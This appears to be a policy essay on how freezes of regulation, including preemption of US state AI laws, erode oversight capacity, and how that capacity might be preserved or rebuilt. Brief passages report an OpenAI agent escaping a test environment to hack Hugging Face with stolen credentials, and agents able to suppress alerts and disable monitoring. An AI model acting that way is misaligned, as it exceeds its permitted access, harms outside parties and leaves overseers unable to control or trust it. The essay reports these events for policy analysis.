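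A smaller bureau could save money with little harm to consumers if state regulators can do the same job. But the bureau has not said what counts as ample authority or which companies it means to leave to the states. It has also stopped taking part in examinations that several states run together and withdrawn from joint enforcement cases. State regulators may therefore have to do more with less federal help.

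Cybersecurity offers clearer evidence of lost capacity, because weaker protection for the bureau's own data was not one of its stated priorities. Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* reports that a federal watchdog found the bureau had failed to fix serious weaknesses promptly or keep consistent track of its data, and that staff losses had hampered its efforts.

The effect on consumers is harder to establish. Legum and his colleagues, who are highly critical of the administration, report that at least two companies no longer had to reimburse customers although they had already agreed to. Those customers lost money directly, but the number of dropped cases does not measure how many people lenders have cheated since. Complaints might give a better idea. The bureau still collects them, but it has said it will stop publishing consumers' own accounts and its charts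 of the data, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. The bureau recently changed its complaint system and did not answer GAO's questions about how it maintains and analyses the data. Its general counsel called the matter a "non-existent issue", according to FedScoop's *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (2026).

The bureau has also taken more than a decade of guidance and public records off its website, including reports on its supervision of companies, according to *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026). The bureau may still have internal copies, so a future director might lose little, but companies and state officials who used the documents to learn how the bureau interpreted the law have already lost easy access to them.

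Researchers could still measure the harm later by comparing fees and complaints at banks above and below $10 billion in assets, before and after February 2025. The CFPB examines the larger banks, while other federal regulators check the smaller ones for compliance with the same consumer laws. The comparison would resemble the study of the ninth district. It would reveal less about payday lenders and other nonbank companies, because many of them have no other federal supervisor and so no obvious comparison group.

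### Applying the Dallas result to a freeze

The evidence of harm is strongest for the loss of experienced staff. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the ninth district with eleven others that kept their supervisors, and found that its extra risk-taking stopped growing when supervisors returned. There is no comparable evidence for swaps, and the CFPB's retreat is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on consumers.

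However, the ninth district was never under a freeze. Its supervisors left because their jobs moved to another state, so the study is not evidence that people leave when a legislature takes away their authority. CISA's chemical-security posts were still nearly all filled more than a year after the agency lost its powers. Many freezes also stop only the writing of new rules. During the fuel-economy ban and the spaceflight moratorium, officials kept checking whether companies followed existing rules, which is the work that collapsed in the ninth district.

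The study is more relevant to the period just after a freeze, if the staff have left by then. The agency would have its powers back but too few people to use them, like the two supervisors who divided the ninth district between them. The thrifts took on the extra risk in little more than two years, less time than several agencies in earlier cases needed to recover. The district could borrow 250 trained people from eleven sister offices that did the same job. A national regulator usually has no sister offices, though state or foreign regulators might be able to lend it some staff.

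## What freezes on AI oversight would stop, and what capacity exists to lose

The thrift supervisors who left Little Rock took years of experience with them. Few officials who oversee AI have that kind of experience yet, because the first state laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models date only from 2025. How much capacity would be lost in a freeze depends on which of these officials it stopped and what they can already do. As of December 2026, no federal law bars American states from regulating AI. Congress and the White House have tried several ways of stopping them, and the proposals differ a good deal in what officials could still do.

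### Ten years without state enforcement

The budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), states could have kept laws that made AI easier to build or use. Negotiators cut the ban to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

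State attorneys general, who enforce most consumer law, could still have used general laws, but it was unclear which laws counted as general. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds that experts agree very little on what "generally applicable" means, although preemption proposals often rely on the phrase. An office that is unsure of its powers may stop more work than it has to, as NHTSA may have done when it dropped its economic analysis.

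Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock call the proposed ban on state AI laws unprecedented in *Radical Optionality*, their essay on preparing governments for transformative AI. They argue that Congress had overridden state laws on new technologies before, but only after deciding how the federal government would treat those technologies. They also doubt that Congress would have revisited the ban, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

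The states had little specialised AI oversight to lose in July 2025. Most of their current oversight of frontier models came later. California's governor signed a frontier law in September 2025 and New York's signed one that December. Illinois followed in 2026. If the Senate had kept the ban, these states would have had little reason to create reporting channels or auditing rules they could not enforce. As with the FAA and space passengers, the ban would mainly have kept expertise from forming.

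### A defence bill and an executive order

Republicans in Congress tried again that autumn to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter in which 36 state attorneys general opposed a preemption clause in the annual defence bill. Congress passed the bill without the clause.

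In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on national AI policy. According to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026), he wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. Under the order, states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

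A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so state officials could keep enforcing their laws unless a court stopped them. The order could still weaken their work. A small office that expects a federal lawsuit may spend its time defending its law instead of enforcing it, and a legislature that fears losing grants may not fund the office at all. Most of this harm would fall on states with few lawyers to spare.

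### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft law that would create new federal oversight and bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still apply general laws and regulate how people use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. "Development" covers what a company does with a model before release, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

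The draft would leave state attorneys general with more to do than the 2025 proposal would. Frontier developers would report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Attorneys general could choose to receive the same reports, along with safety audit results, and could go to court to enforce the federal rules. State officials could therefore keep learning about the companies while barred from writing rules for them. That is closer to what the FAA does under its moratorium than to what happened to CISA's chemical inspectors.

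However, the information companies report would change. New York and Illinois give companies 72 hours to report an incident, while the draft would normally allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of an incident does not require actual harm, making it broader than the state laws in that respect. But the definition leaves out cases where a model uses deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring. The draft also has no equivalent of the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require from large developers.

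The sponsors and their critics disagree about how many state laws the draft would override. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists a California law on describing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-made images, audio and video. It describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because the draft would put similar rules into federal law. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, so a state could not regulate training by calling its law a rule on sales. He thinks the draft would almost certainly also override a Texas law against developing AI for certain harmful purposes, a Colorado law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy rules. It is less clear whether the draft would override state laws that protect children from chatbots, because a company might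 have to retrain its model to comply.

On the federal side, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire independent auditors licensed by CAISI. The first audit would be due within a year, with further audits every six months. CAISI could order extra audits, and the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for companies' safety documents. Fines could reach $1 million a day. But Bullock notes that the draft is unclear about what a company must do if an auditor finds its precautions inadequate.

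The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. If Congress passed the draft in 2027, the ban on state laws would end in 2030, after the last year of authorised funding. Congress often keeps funding programmes whose authorisations have expired, so CAISI might not lose its budget. Still, the draft would make the limit on the states certain while leaving the size of the federal replacement for state oversight to later votes.

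### After the November elections

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is possible. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. He sees this as a chance for a modest law that deals with the main concerns.

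Obernolte and Trahan had not formally introduced the draft by July, and bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January. A broad ban on state AI laws looks less likely than it did in 2025, because it would need Democratic votes in both chambers. A narrower ban attached to federal safety rules remains possible. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not do so quickly.

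### Europe puts off its rules

The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would move the start from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most of these systems, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices. The Commission proposed the delay partly because technical standards were late and some countries had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

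National authorities keep their mandate during the delay. They can hire, train inspectors and write guidance, and can already act against uses of AI that the law bans outright. The Commission's AI Office also oversees general-purpose models, whose developers have their own reporting duties. The delay could therefore help an authority that would not have been ready in 2026. But an authority that expects another postponement may put off hiring, as the FAA's space office put off updating its guidance. *Radical Optionality* reports that the EU, like the US, is already struggling to fill important AI posts.

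### State offices, their money and their cases

California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties. But the law gives the state little say over the quality of what companies publish. Bullock cites Elon Musk's xAI, which complies by publishing a safety framework that describes its precautions in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

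California's privacy agency probably has the most secure budget. The 2020 ballot measure that created it guarantees at least $10 million a year, rising with the cost of living, for all its privacy work, of which AI is only a part. The agency has written rules on automated decisions in areas such as jobs and loans, and businesses must follow them from 2027. Trahan's office expects consumer privacy laws to survive the June draft, but Bullock thinks some of these rules would not survive.

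New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the state's frontier AI law, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. Illinois requires independent audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to set standards for them. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient.

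Counting regulators' AI staff is harder than listing their powers. In most attorney general's offices, consumer-protection lawyers who also work on other industries handle AI cases. An office can hire an expert witness for technical help on a case, so it may employ few specialists and still bring a serious lawsuit. Bullock argues that the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more regulatory capacity than the states, but he does not count specialists on either side. Much of the federal capacity he has in mind is general experience writing rules, which the Commerce Department has and CAISI mostly does not.

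| Body | What it can do about AI in 2026 | Known money or cases | What the June 2026 draft would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Enforce the frontier law and general laws | Sued OpenAI in November 2026 | Could enforce the federal rules instead of the state's |
| California privacy agency | Make and enforce rules on automated decisions | At least $10 million a year for all privacy work | Might lose some of those rules |
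| New York Department of Financial Services | Write rules under the state's frontier law | No cases yet; the law starts in 2027 | Would lose most or all of that role |
| Illinois | Require audits of large frontier developers | No cases yet; the law was not in force in July 2026 | Federal audits would replace its own |
| Florida attorney general | Enforce general laws | Sued OpenAI in June 2026 | Probably little |
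| CAISI | Test models and write voluntary guidelines | $15 million a year | Could license auditors and make rules, with up to $100 million a year |

### Suing OpenAI under old laws

The attorneys general of Florida and California have both sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with Florida filing first, in June 2026. Florida's suit, announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the legal grounds, which include negligence, public nuisance and violations of the state's deceptive trade practices law, and none of them depends on a law about AI.

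California's case began with a cyberattack. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

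Bonta sued on 16 November, less than four months after the disclosure. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He says this endangered the public enough to be a public nuisance, a general legal claim that long predates AI. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

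The suit supports the view that general laws keep officials in practice, since Bonta's lawyers had to learn how OpenAI trains and tests models. They also relied partly on the company's own disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Without such disclosures, voluntary or required by law, a state office would find it much harder to know what to investigate.

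The 2025 moratorium and the June draft would probably both have allowed the suit, because they exempted general laws. OpenAI could still have argued that an order to change how it develops models regulates AI development, whatever the order's legal basis, so a freeze might have slowed the case even if California eventually won that argument.

### What CAISI has

Congress gives CAISI $15 million a year. If a technical specialist costs an assumed $300,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, that budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. A budget of $100 million would pay for about 330. The June draft would also let CAISI pay above normal civil-service rates, which matters because AI companies can offer many times a government salary.

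CAISI cannot require companies to submit their models. It tests models that developers share voluntarily, and sometimes does so jointly with its British counterpart. A ban on state laws would not affect this work. It might lead companies to deal with CAISI more, but it would not make CAISI any larger.

The office's size would also limit how well it could carry out any new duties. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to make CAISI test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished by a deadline. The requirement would mean little if CAISI lacked the people and tools to keep up with new models. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by private auditors, since there are only about five leading developers. CAISI would need many more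 testers to do this, while the June draft would mainly need officials who can write rules and judge auditors.

Other parts of the government have some of the necessary skills. A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary checks of new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Bullock says the National Security Agency leads them. The agency's specialists know a great deal about computer security, but they work mostly in secret and have little experience regulating companies in public.

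### Expertise without powers in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute is the best example of a government body building expertise without legal authority. The British government created it in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. It cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release, but it has enough expertise to test frontier models before their release and share the results with CAISI. *Radical Optionality* calls it world-leading.

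The British institute has had steady political support and a lot of money. Winter and Bullock report that its government funding is roughly ten times CAISI's, and that Conservative and Labour governments have both made hiring researchers from leading AI companies a formal target. The institute depends on those companies to let it test their models before release. They have reason to agree, since outside testers may find dangerous flaws early, but they could change their minds.

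Gailmard and Patty's model, in which officials learn in order to gain influence, can partly explain the institute's success. A tester who persuades a company to fix an AI model before release has influence without legal power. Testing skills are also valuable outside government, so people have a reason to acquire them even if the job offers no authority. This makes it easy for testers to leave, however, so the institute has to keep competing for staff with the companies it tests.

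The institute shows that staff can become experts without legal powers. It is weaker evidence about a freeze, because nobody has ever taken powers away from it or told it to stop testing. It has also never had to write binding rules or defend a fine in court, so if Parliament made it a regulator, it would have excellent testers but would need to recruit or train people for much of the legal work.

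CISA's chemical-security unit lost most of its staff in the 2025 cuts, well after it had lost its powers. The British institute could lose its expertise in the same way if political support ended.

An American state could copy parts of the British approach during a freeze, since preemption would not normally stop it from hiring researchers. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* proposes independent technical expertise for Congress and state attorneys general. But a company might not want to give fifty states early access to its models, and Winter and Bullock doubt that most states could handle the most sensitive information securely.

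### Who has made the capacity argument?

Most of the debate about preemption has been about which rules should apply. Supporters want to spare companies from conflicting state laws, and Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Opponents mostly warn about harm to the public while states cannot act. The 36 attorneys general stressed risks to children. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the June draft would turn minimum protections into a federal maximum. None of these arguments depends on officials losing skill.

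Winter and Bullock make the fullest case about capacity. They argue that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years and that nobody can predict its risks well. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to start collecting information and hire more experts than they currently need, because institutions take so long to build. They criticized the 2025 moratorium mainly because it would remove the states' options without creating federal ones. They consider worries about conflicting state rules for frontier developers reasonable but "almost purely hypothetical" so far.

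The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) calls for more in-house AI expertise at existing agencies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, recommends that the government improve its ability to follow AI developments, adapt its policies and respond to incidents. Wallsten, in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, warns that the longer governments wait, the more their policies will rest on untested foundations.

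These writers worry mainly that the federal government will never build enough capacity. Little of the debate is about state officials losing skills they already have. Bullock cites the states' limited capacity as an argument for federal regulation. But he thinks the June draft, as written, would do more harm than good, because states might otherwise pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. He would support a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

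Winter and Bullock accept that a government with more regulators could find more reasons to regulate, which is a common objection to building capacity early. But they think elected officials can restrain an agency without keeping it ignorant. They also worry about governments abusing emergency powers over AI companies, so their proposals leave out a large expansion of those powers.

Bullock's strongest example of what happens without preparation is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid the AI company Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock does not claim to know whether the decision was right, since that depends on how serious the model's security problem was. He objects that officials seemed surprised and had to improvise with powers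 that Congress had not designed for AI, which gave the company no proper chance to contest the decision.

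## Could lost AI oversight capacity be rebuilt in time?

NHTSA wrote a full fuel-economy rule about 15 months after its six-year ban ended, and the NRC finished its Yucca Mountain safety report about a year after restarting work. A government that lifted a freeze on AI regulation in an emergency might not have that long. Its officials would face a technology that changes much faster than trucks or nuclear waste, and they would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. But they might be able to borrow much of the expertise they lacked.

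### Knowledge that goes out of date in months

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that people could solve in full and on which the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. By then, an official still relying on what they had learned in spring about the limits of the best models would have been badly wrong. The test does not measure danger, but regulators also need to know what models can do when deciding which ones need scrutiny.

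The equation for a frozen agency's expertise can include this ageing. Suppose 15 per cent of the expertise leaves with departing staff each year, another 20 per cent goes out of date, and nobody is replaced. The agency has 27 per cent of its expertise left after three years and about 1 per cent after ten. Even if nobody leaves, it has 51 per cent after three years and 11 per cent after ten. The 20 per cent is an assumption, and probably too low for knowledge of particular models. If that knowledge halved every six months, less than 2 per cent would remain after three years.

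These figures can also support the opposite conclusion. If knowledge ages this fast, an agency gains little by keeping its specialists through a freeze, because a researcher who left an AI company last month knows more about current systems than an official who has been idle for three years. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) makes a similar argument about emergencies. It says that the most current expertise is usually at the technological frontier, mostly outside government, and that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much. It recommends ways to bring in outsiders quickly, though it also considers permanent capacity important.

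### Skills that last longer

The case for fresh hires is strong for knowledge of particular systems, such as which tricks get past a model's safeguards or how well it scores on this year's tests, but much weaker for the rest of a regulator's work. Investigators need to know how to demand documents, question witnesses and preserve evidence, and these methods change slowly. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, rests on a legal doctrine far older than AI. Knowing how to draft a rule that survives a court challenge also stays useful, as NHTSA's quick return to rule-writing suggests, and so does knowing how to handle companies' secrets in a way that makes them willing to share more.

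Some oversight skills, such as designing a fair test or spotting a gap in a company's safety argument, carry over to new models but need regular practice on current ones.

The equation can be applied separately to the two kinds of expertise. Suppose half of an agency's expertise is technical knowledge that ages by 20 per cent a year, half is regulatory skill that does not age, and 15 per cent of each leaves annually. After three years the agency has 27 per cent of its technical knowledge and 61 per cent of its regulatory skill. After ten years it has about 1 per cent of its technical knowledge and 20 per cent of its regulatory skill. On these assumptions, an agency facing a long freeze should try hardest to keep its lawyers and investigators, and plan to hire mostly new technical staff.

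Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that US government attorneys were quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. Federal employees as a whole were leaving at about their usual rate. These figures come from official workforce data up to August and cover the whole government, so they do not show what is happening in the few offices that work on AI. Lawyers are also easier to replace than AI researchers, though new ones still have to learn the agency's procedures and past cases.

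An agency that let all its technical staff go would also struggle to choose their replacements. LawAI found that federal hiring managers often lack the knowledge to evaluate specialists quickly. Keeping even a few experienced testers could make later hiring faster and better.

### Recruiting AI experts in 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently tried to hire technologists soon after losing many of them. About 322,000 federal employees left between January and November 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). The administration pushed out almost 20,000 technology employees, then launched the US Tech Force to recruit 1,000 early-career engineers, perhaps by the end of March 2026. By May the programme had hired 180 to 200 people, but only ten had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists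 last year* (2026). It had about 500 engineers by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

That is slower than planned but fast by federal standards. The Biden administration hired around 250 people in the first year of its AI Talent Surge, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. A government can recruit hundreds of technical people within a year if its leaders make it a priority. But Tech Force members mainly modernise the government's own systems, and they serve for two years, so a recruit who joined at the start of a three-year freeze would leave before it ended.

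The federal government is advertising fewer permanent AI jobs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but 160 full-time listings that required AI expertise from the start of 2025 to the report's publication in April 2026. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, and most of the jobs involve using AI rather than overseeing companies. Brookings adds that many of the experts hired in 2024 were probably still on probation in early 2025, which made them easier to dismiss. Nobody has established how many were dismissed.

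Pay is an obvious obstacle. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* gives an illustrative comparison between an entry-level federal salary of $55,000 and $145,000 at a mid-tier technology firm. The gap is larger for senior people. Jobs at the EU's AI Office paid between $55,000 and $120,000 in late 2025, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

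Authority seems to matter less to AI specialists than the decay argument would predict. The UK AI Security Institute grew faster than the AI Office, even though only the AI Office had a law to enforce. By August 2025, two years after its creation, the institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. At least two people had moved there from the AI Office that year. Transformer attributes the difference in growth to money, freedom from ordinary civil-service procedures, and nationality rules. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and supplements their salaries with a "technical talent allowance", according to UK AISI's *Careers*. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and tries to balance its staff among 27 countries.

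The two bodies differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that authority is irrelevant, but it does suggest that a frozen office could still attract testers if it had money and flexible pay. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes Peter Wallich, a former adviser to the institute, on the remaining difficulties, which include rigid promotion structures and security checks that keep out experts who have not lived in Britain for long.

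CAISI, the American testing centre, has deteriorated without any freeze, though it never had the power to compel companies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes staff departures, a halt to published research, and a director hired and fired within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The AP puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while other accounts give $15 million. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. None of its six teams was hiring at the end of September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

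The European Commission's AI Office has been growing. Its safety unit had more than 40 people in 2026, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two units that enforce the rules on AI models employed 71 people that summer and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

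| Body | Staff | Recruitment in 2026 | Access to companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Small teams, with recent departures | No openings on its six teams in September | Voluntary |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | No technical openings in November | Voluntary |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit | Advertising new contract posts | Compulsory where necessary since August |

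The British institute may have had no technical openings because it was fully staffed. It took about two years to build its team from nothing, with strong political backing. That is probably a better guide to rebuilding technical capacity than NHTSA's 15 months, because NHTSA could rely on experts at EPA and the Volpe Center. Two years is a long time in a field where ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to solved in eight months.

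### Borrowing people and knowledge

A regulator that had to rebuild quickly could use outside experts and companies. The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to two-year terms on a panel that will help it enforce the AI Act, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). CAISI has a partnership with the company Scale AI, which in October published a test to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported.

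However, the supply of such people is limited. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own small unit. In a crisis, several governments and the companies would want the same few people.

Red tape would delay them too. LawAI found that even the fast routes into US government jobs routinely take three to six months. Top-secret clearance can take six months to more than a year, and non-citizens usually cannot get it. CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026). One scheme for borrowing staff from outside government excludes for-profit companies, where many experts work. People who own shares in an AI company may have to sell them, which few would do for a job lasting a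 few months.

LawAI proposes a reserve corps of experts who already have clearance and train together, along with standby contracts that an agency can activate immediately. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, also calls for a technology reserve in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Neither proposal requires the power to regulate AI, so a legislature could set up a reserve during a freeze. It would have to keep the membership current, because an expert who joined in the first year might know little about the systems in the third year.

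Outsiders are of limited use if the regulator cannot get them access. Developers know the most about their own models, and the think tank IFP notes that they keep much of this knowledge secret because they compete with each other. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) expect voluntary sharing to be insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness. They suggest that the government prepare a plan for compulsory reporting and testing in case that happens.

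A regulator would need at least the power to demand documents and to test models before release. It would also need access after release because, as Wallich points out, some risks emerge only once companies and government agencies are using a system. To hire outside testers, it would need authority to show them confidential material, and rules against conflicts of interest. Employees who report problems would need legal protection. The regulator would also need a way to act on what it learned, such as the power to order a fix or delay a release.

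An AI regulator would still need some experts of its own. The Office of Thrift Supervision had the power to examine AIG but missed the danger in the company's credit default swaps.

### Writing a freeze that limits the damage

A legislature could write a freeze that stops new rules but leaves regulators able to learn. Many supporters of a freeze would object that such exceptions defeat its purpose, but that depends on the purpose. If the aim is to prevent premature or conflicting rules, most exceptions do little harm, and Thierer's case for a moratorium depends on policymakers learning during it. If the aim is to prevent a new AI regulator from emerging, which R Street also wants, preserving capacity would work against it.

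The most valuable exception to a freeze would probably be the power to collect information. CISA lost its national picture of dangerous chemicals when companies no longer had to report them, and NHTSA had no current data on manufacturers' plans when its ban ended. Europe has tried something similar. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office spent that year receiving information from companies and discussing compliance with them. However, the companies knew when enforcement would begin and might have been less cooperative during an open-ended freeze. Critics can fairly object that reporting is a burden, and that a regulator's questions can push a company to change its behaviour without any rule. Limiting the duty to the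 largest developers would reduce the burden but not remove that pressure.

An exception explicitly permitting hiring and research would address the problem the FAA described to GAO, that it could not recruit specialists for duties it had no authority to perform. The British institute's growth also supports this exception. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, judged that the 2025 proposal would not have affected state laws that set up groups to study AI. But a study group provides much less oversight capacity than a team of testers. Opponents of regulation worry that experts with nothing to enforce will spend their time arguing for new rules. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring the experts to publish their findings and leaving decisions about rules to elected members.

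Money for readiness work would let staff draft possible rules, rehearse responses and build tests. The drafts that MSPB lawyers wrote while the Board could not vote probably helped it clear its backlog. The FAA's record is more mixed, since little of its research money went to the safety of people aboard and its work on technical standards lagged. Companies might object that paying officials to draft rules would lead investors to expect regulation, and so bring back some of the uncertainty the freeze was meant to remove.

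A freeze on AI regulation could copy the spaceflight moratorium's exception for serious incidents. That would allow a quick response, but it would do little alone to preserve capacity, because an agency that had lost its experts would regain its powers when it was least able to use them well. The FAA wrote no passenger-safety rule after the fatal crash of 2014. It is also harder to define which incidents should trigger the exception for AI. A trigger limited to deaths and injuries might have excluded the Hugging Face break-in, while one covering any serious incident might have ended a 2025 moratorium within about a year. As a compromise, the exception could allow only rules that address the failure in question, and those rules could expire unless the legislature approves them.

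A fixed end date gives staff a reason to prepare if they believe it will hold. The FAA's work on passenger safety picked up as each deadline approached and slowed after an extension, and the "1-year freeze" on fuel economy lasted six years. A legislature can't stop its successors from extending a freeze, but it can avoid writing an uncertain end date into the law. The Commission proposed tying the delayed start of the EU's high-risk rules to the readiness of technical standards, but the adopted law sets fixed dates. People who want a freeze to last until there is enough evidence will object that a calendar date is arbitrary. The Alliance for Space Development, for instance, would count years of paying flights instead.

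A preservation plan would be the cheapest of these measures. DOE never approved a formal plan for shutting down its Yucca Mountain work, and it kept the documents but lost the team. CISA kept inspection data from its chemical programme, but not in a form that GAO could rely on. An AI plan would name the people responsible for test code, results and agreements with companies, allow spending on storage, and have departing staff record why they had made important decisions. The saved material would provide little information about future models, but it would spare a new team from designing everything again. The plan would also interfere least with a freeze, because it would place no duty on any company.

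Some opponents of a freeze would find even all these measures inadequate. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, argue that states' advantage is that they can quickly try different rules and compare the results. A regulator barred from acting can study AI companies, but it cannot find out how they would respond to a rule that nobody has imposed.

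Exceptions also do not guarantee that staff will keep their jobs. CISA could keep its chemical specialists after CFATS expired, and for more than a year it did, until the 2025 workforce cuts removed most of them. To protect a team from such cuts, a legislature would have to fund it by name for the whole freeze and set a minimum staff size. A hostile administration could still leave posts empty, as Freeman and Jacobs describe, so the legislature would also need regular staffing reports to notice vacancies in time.
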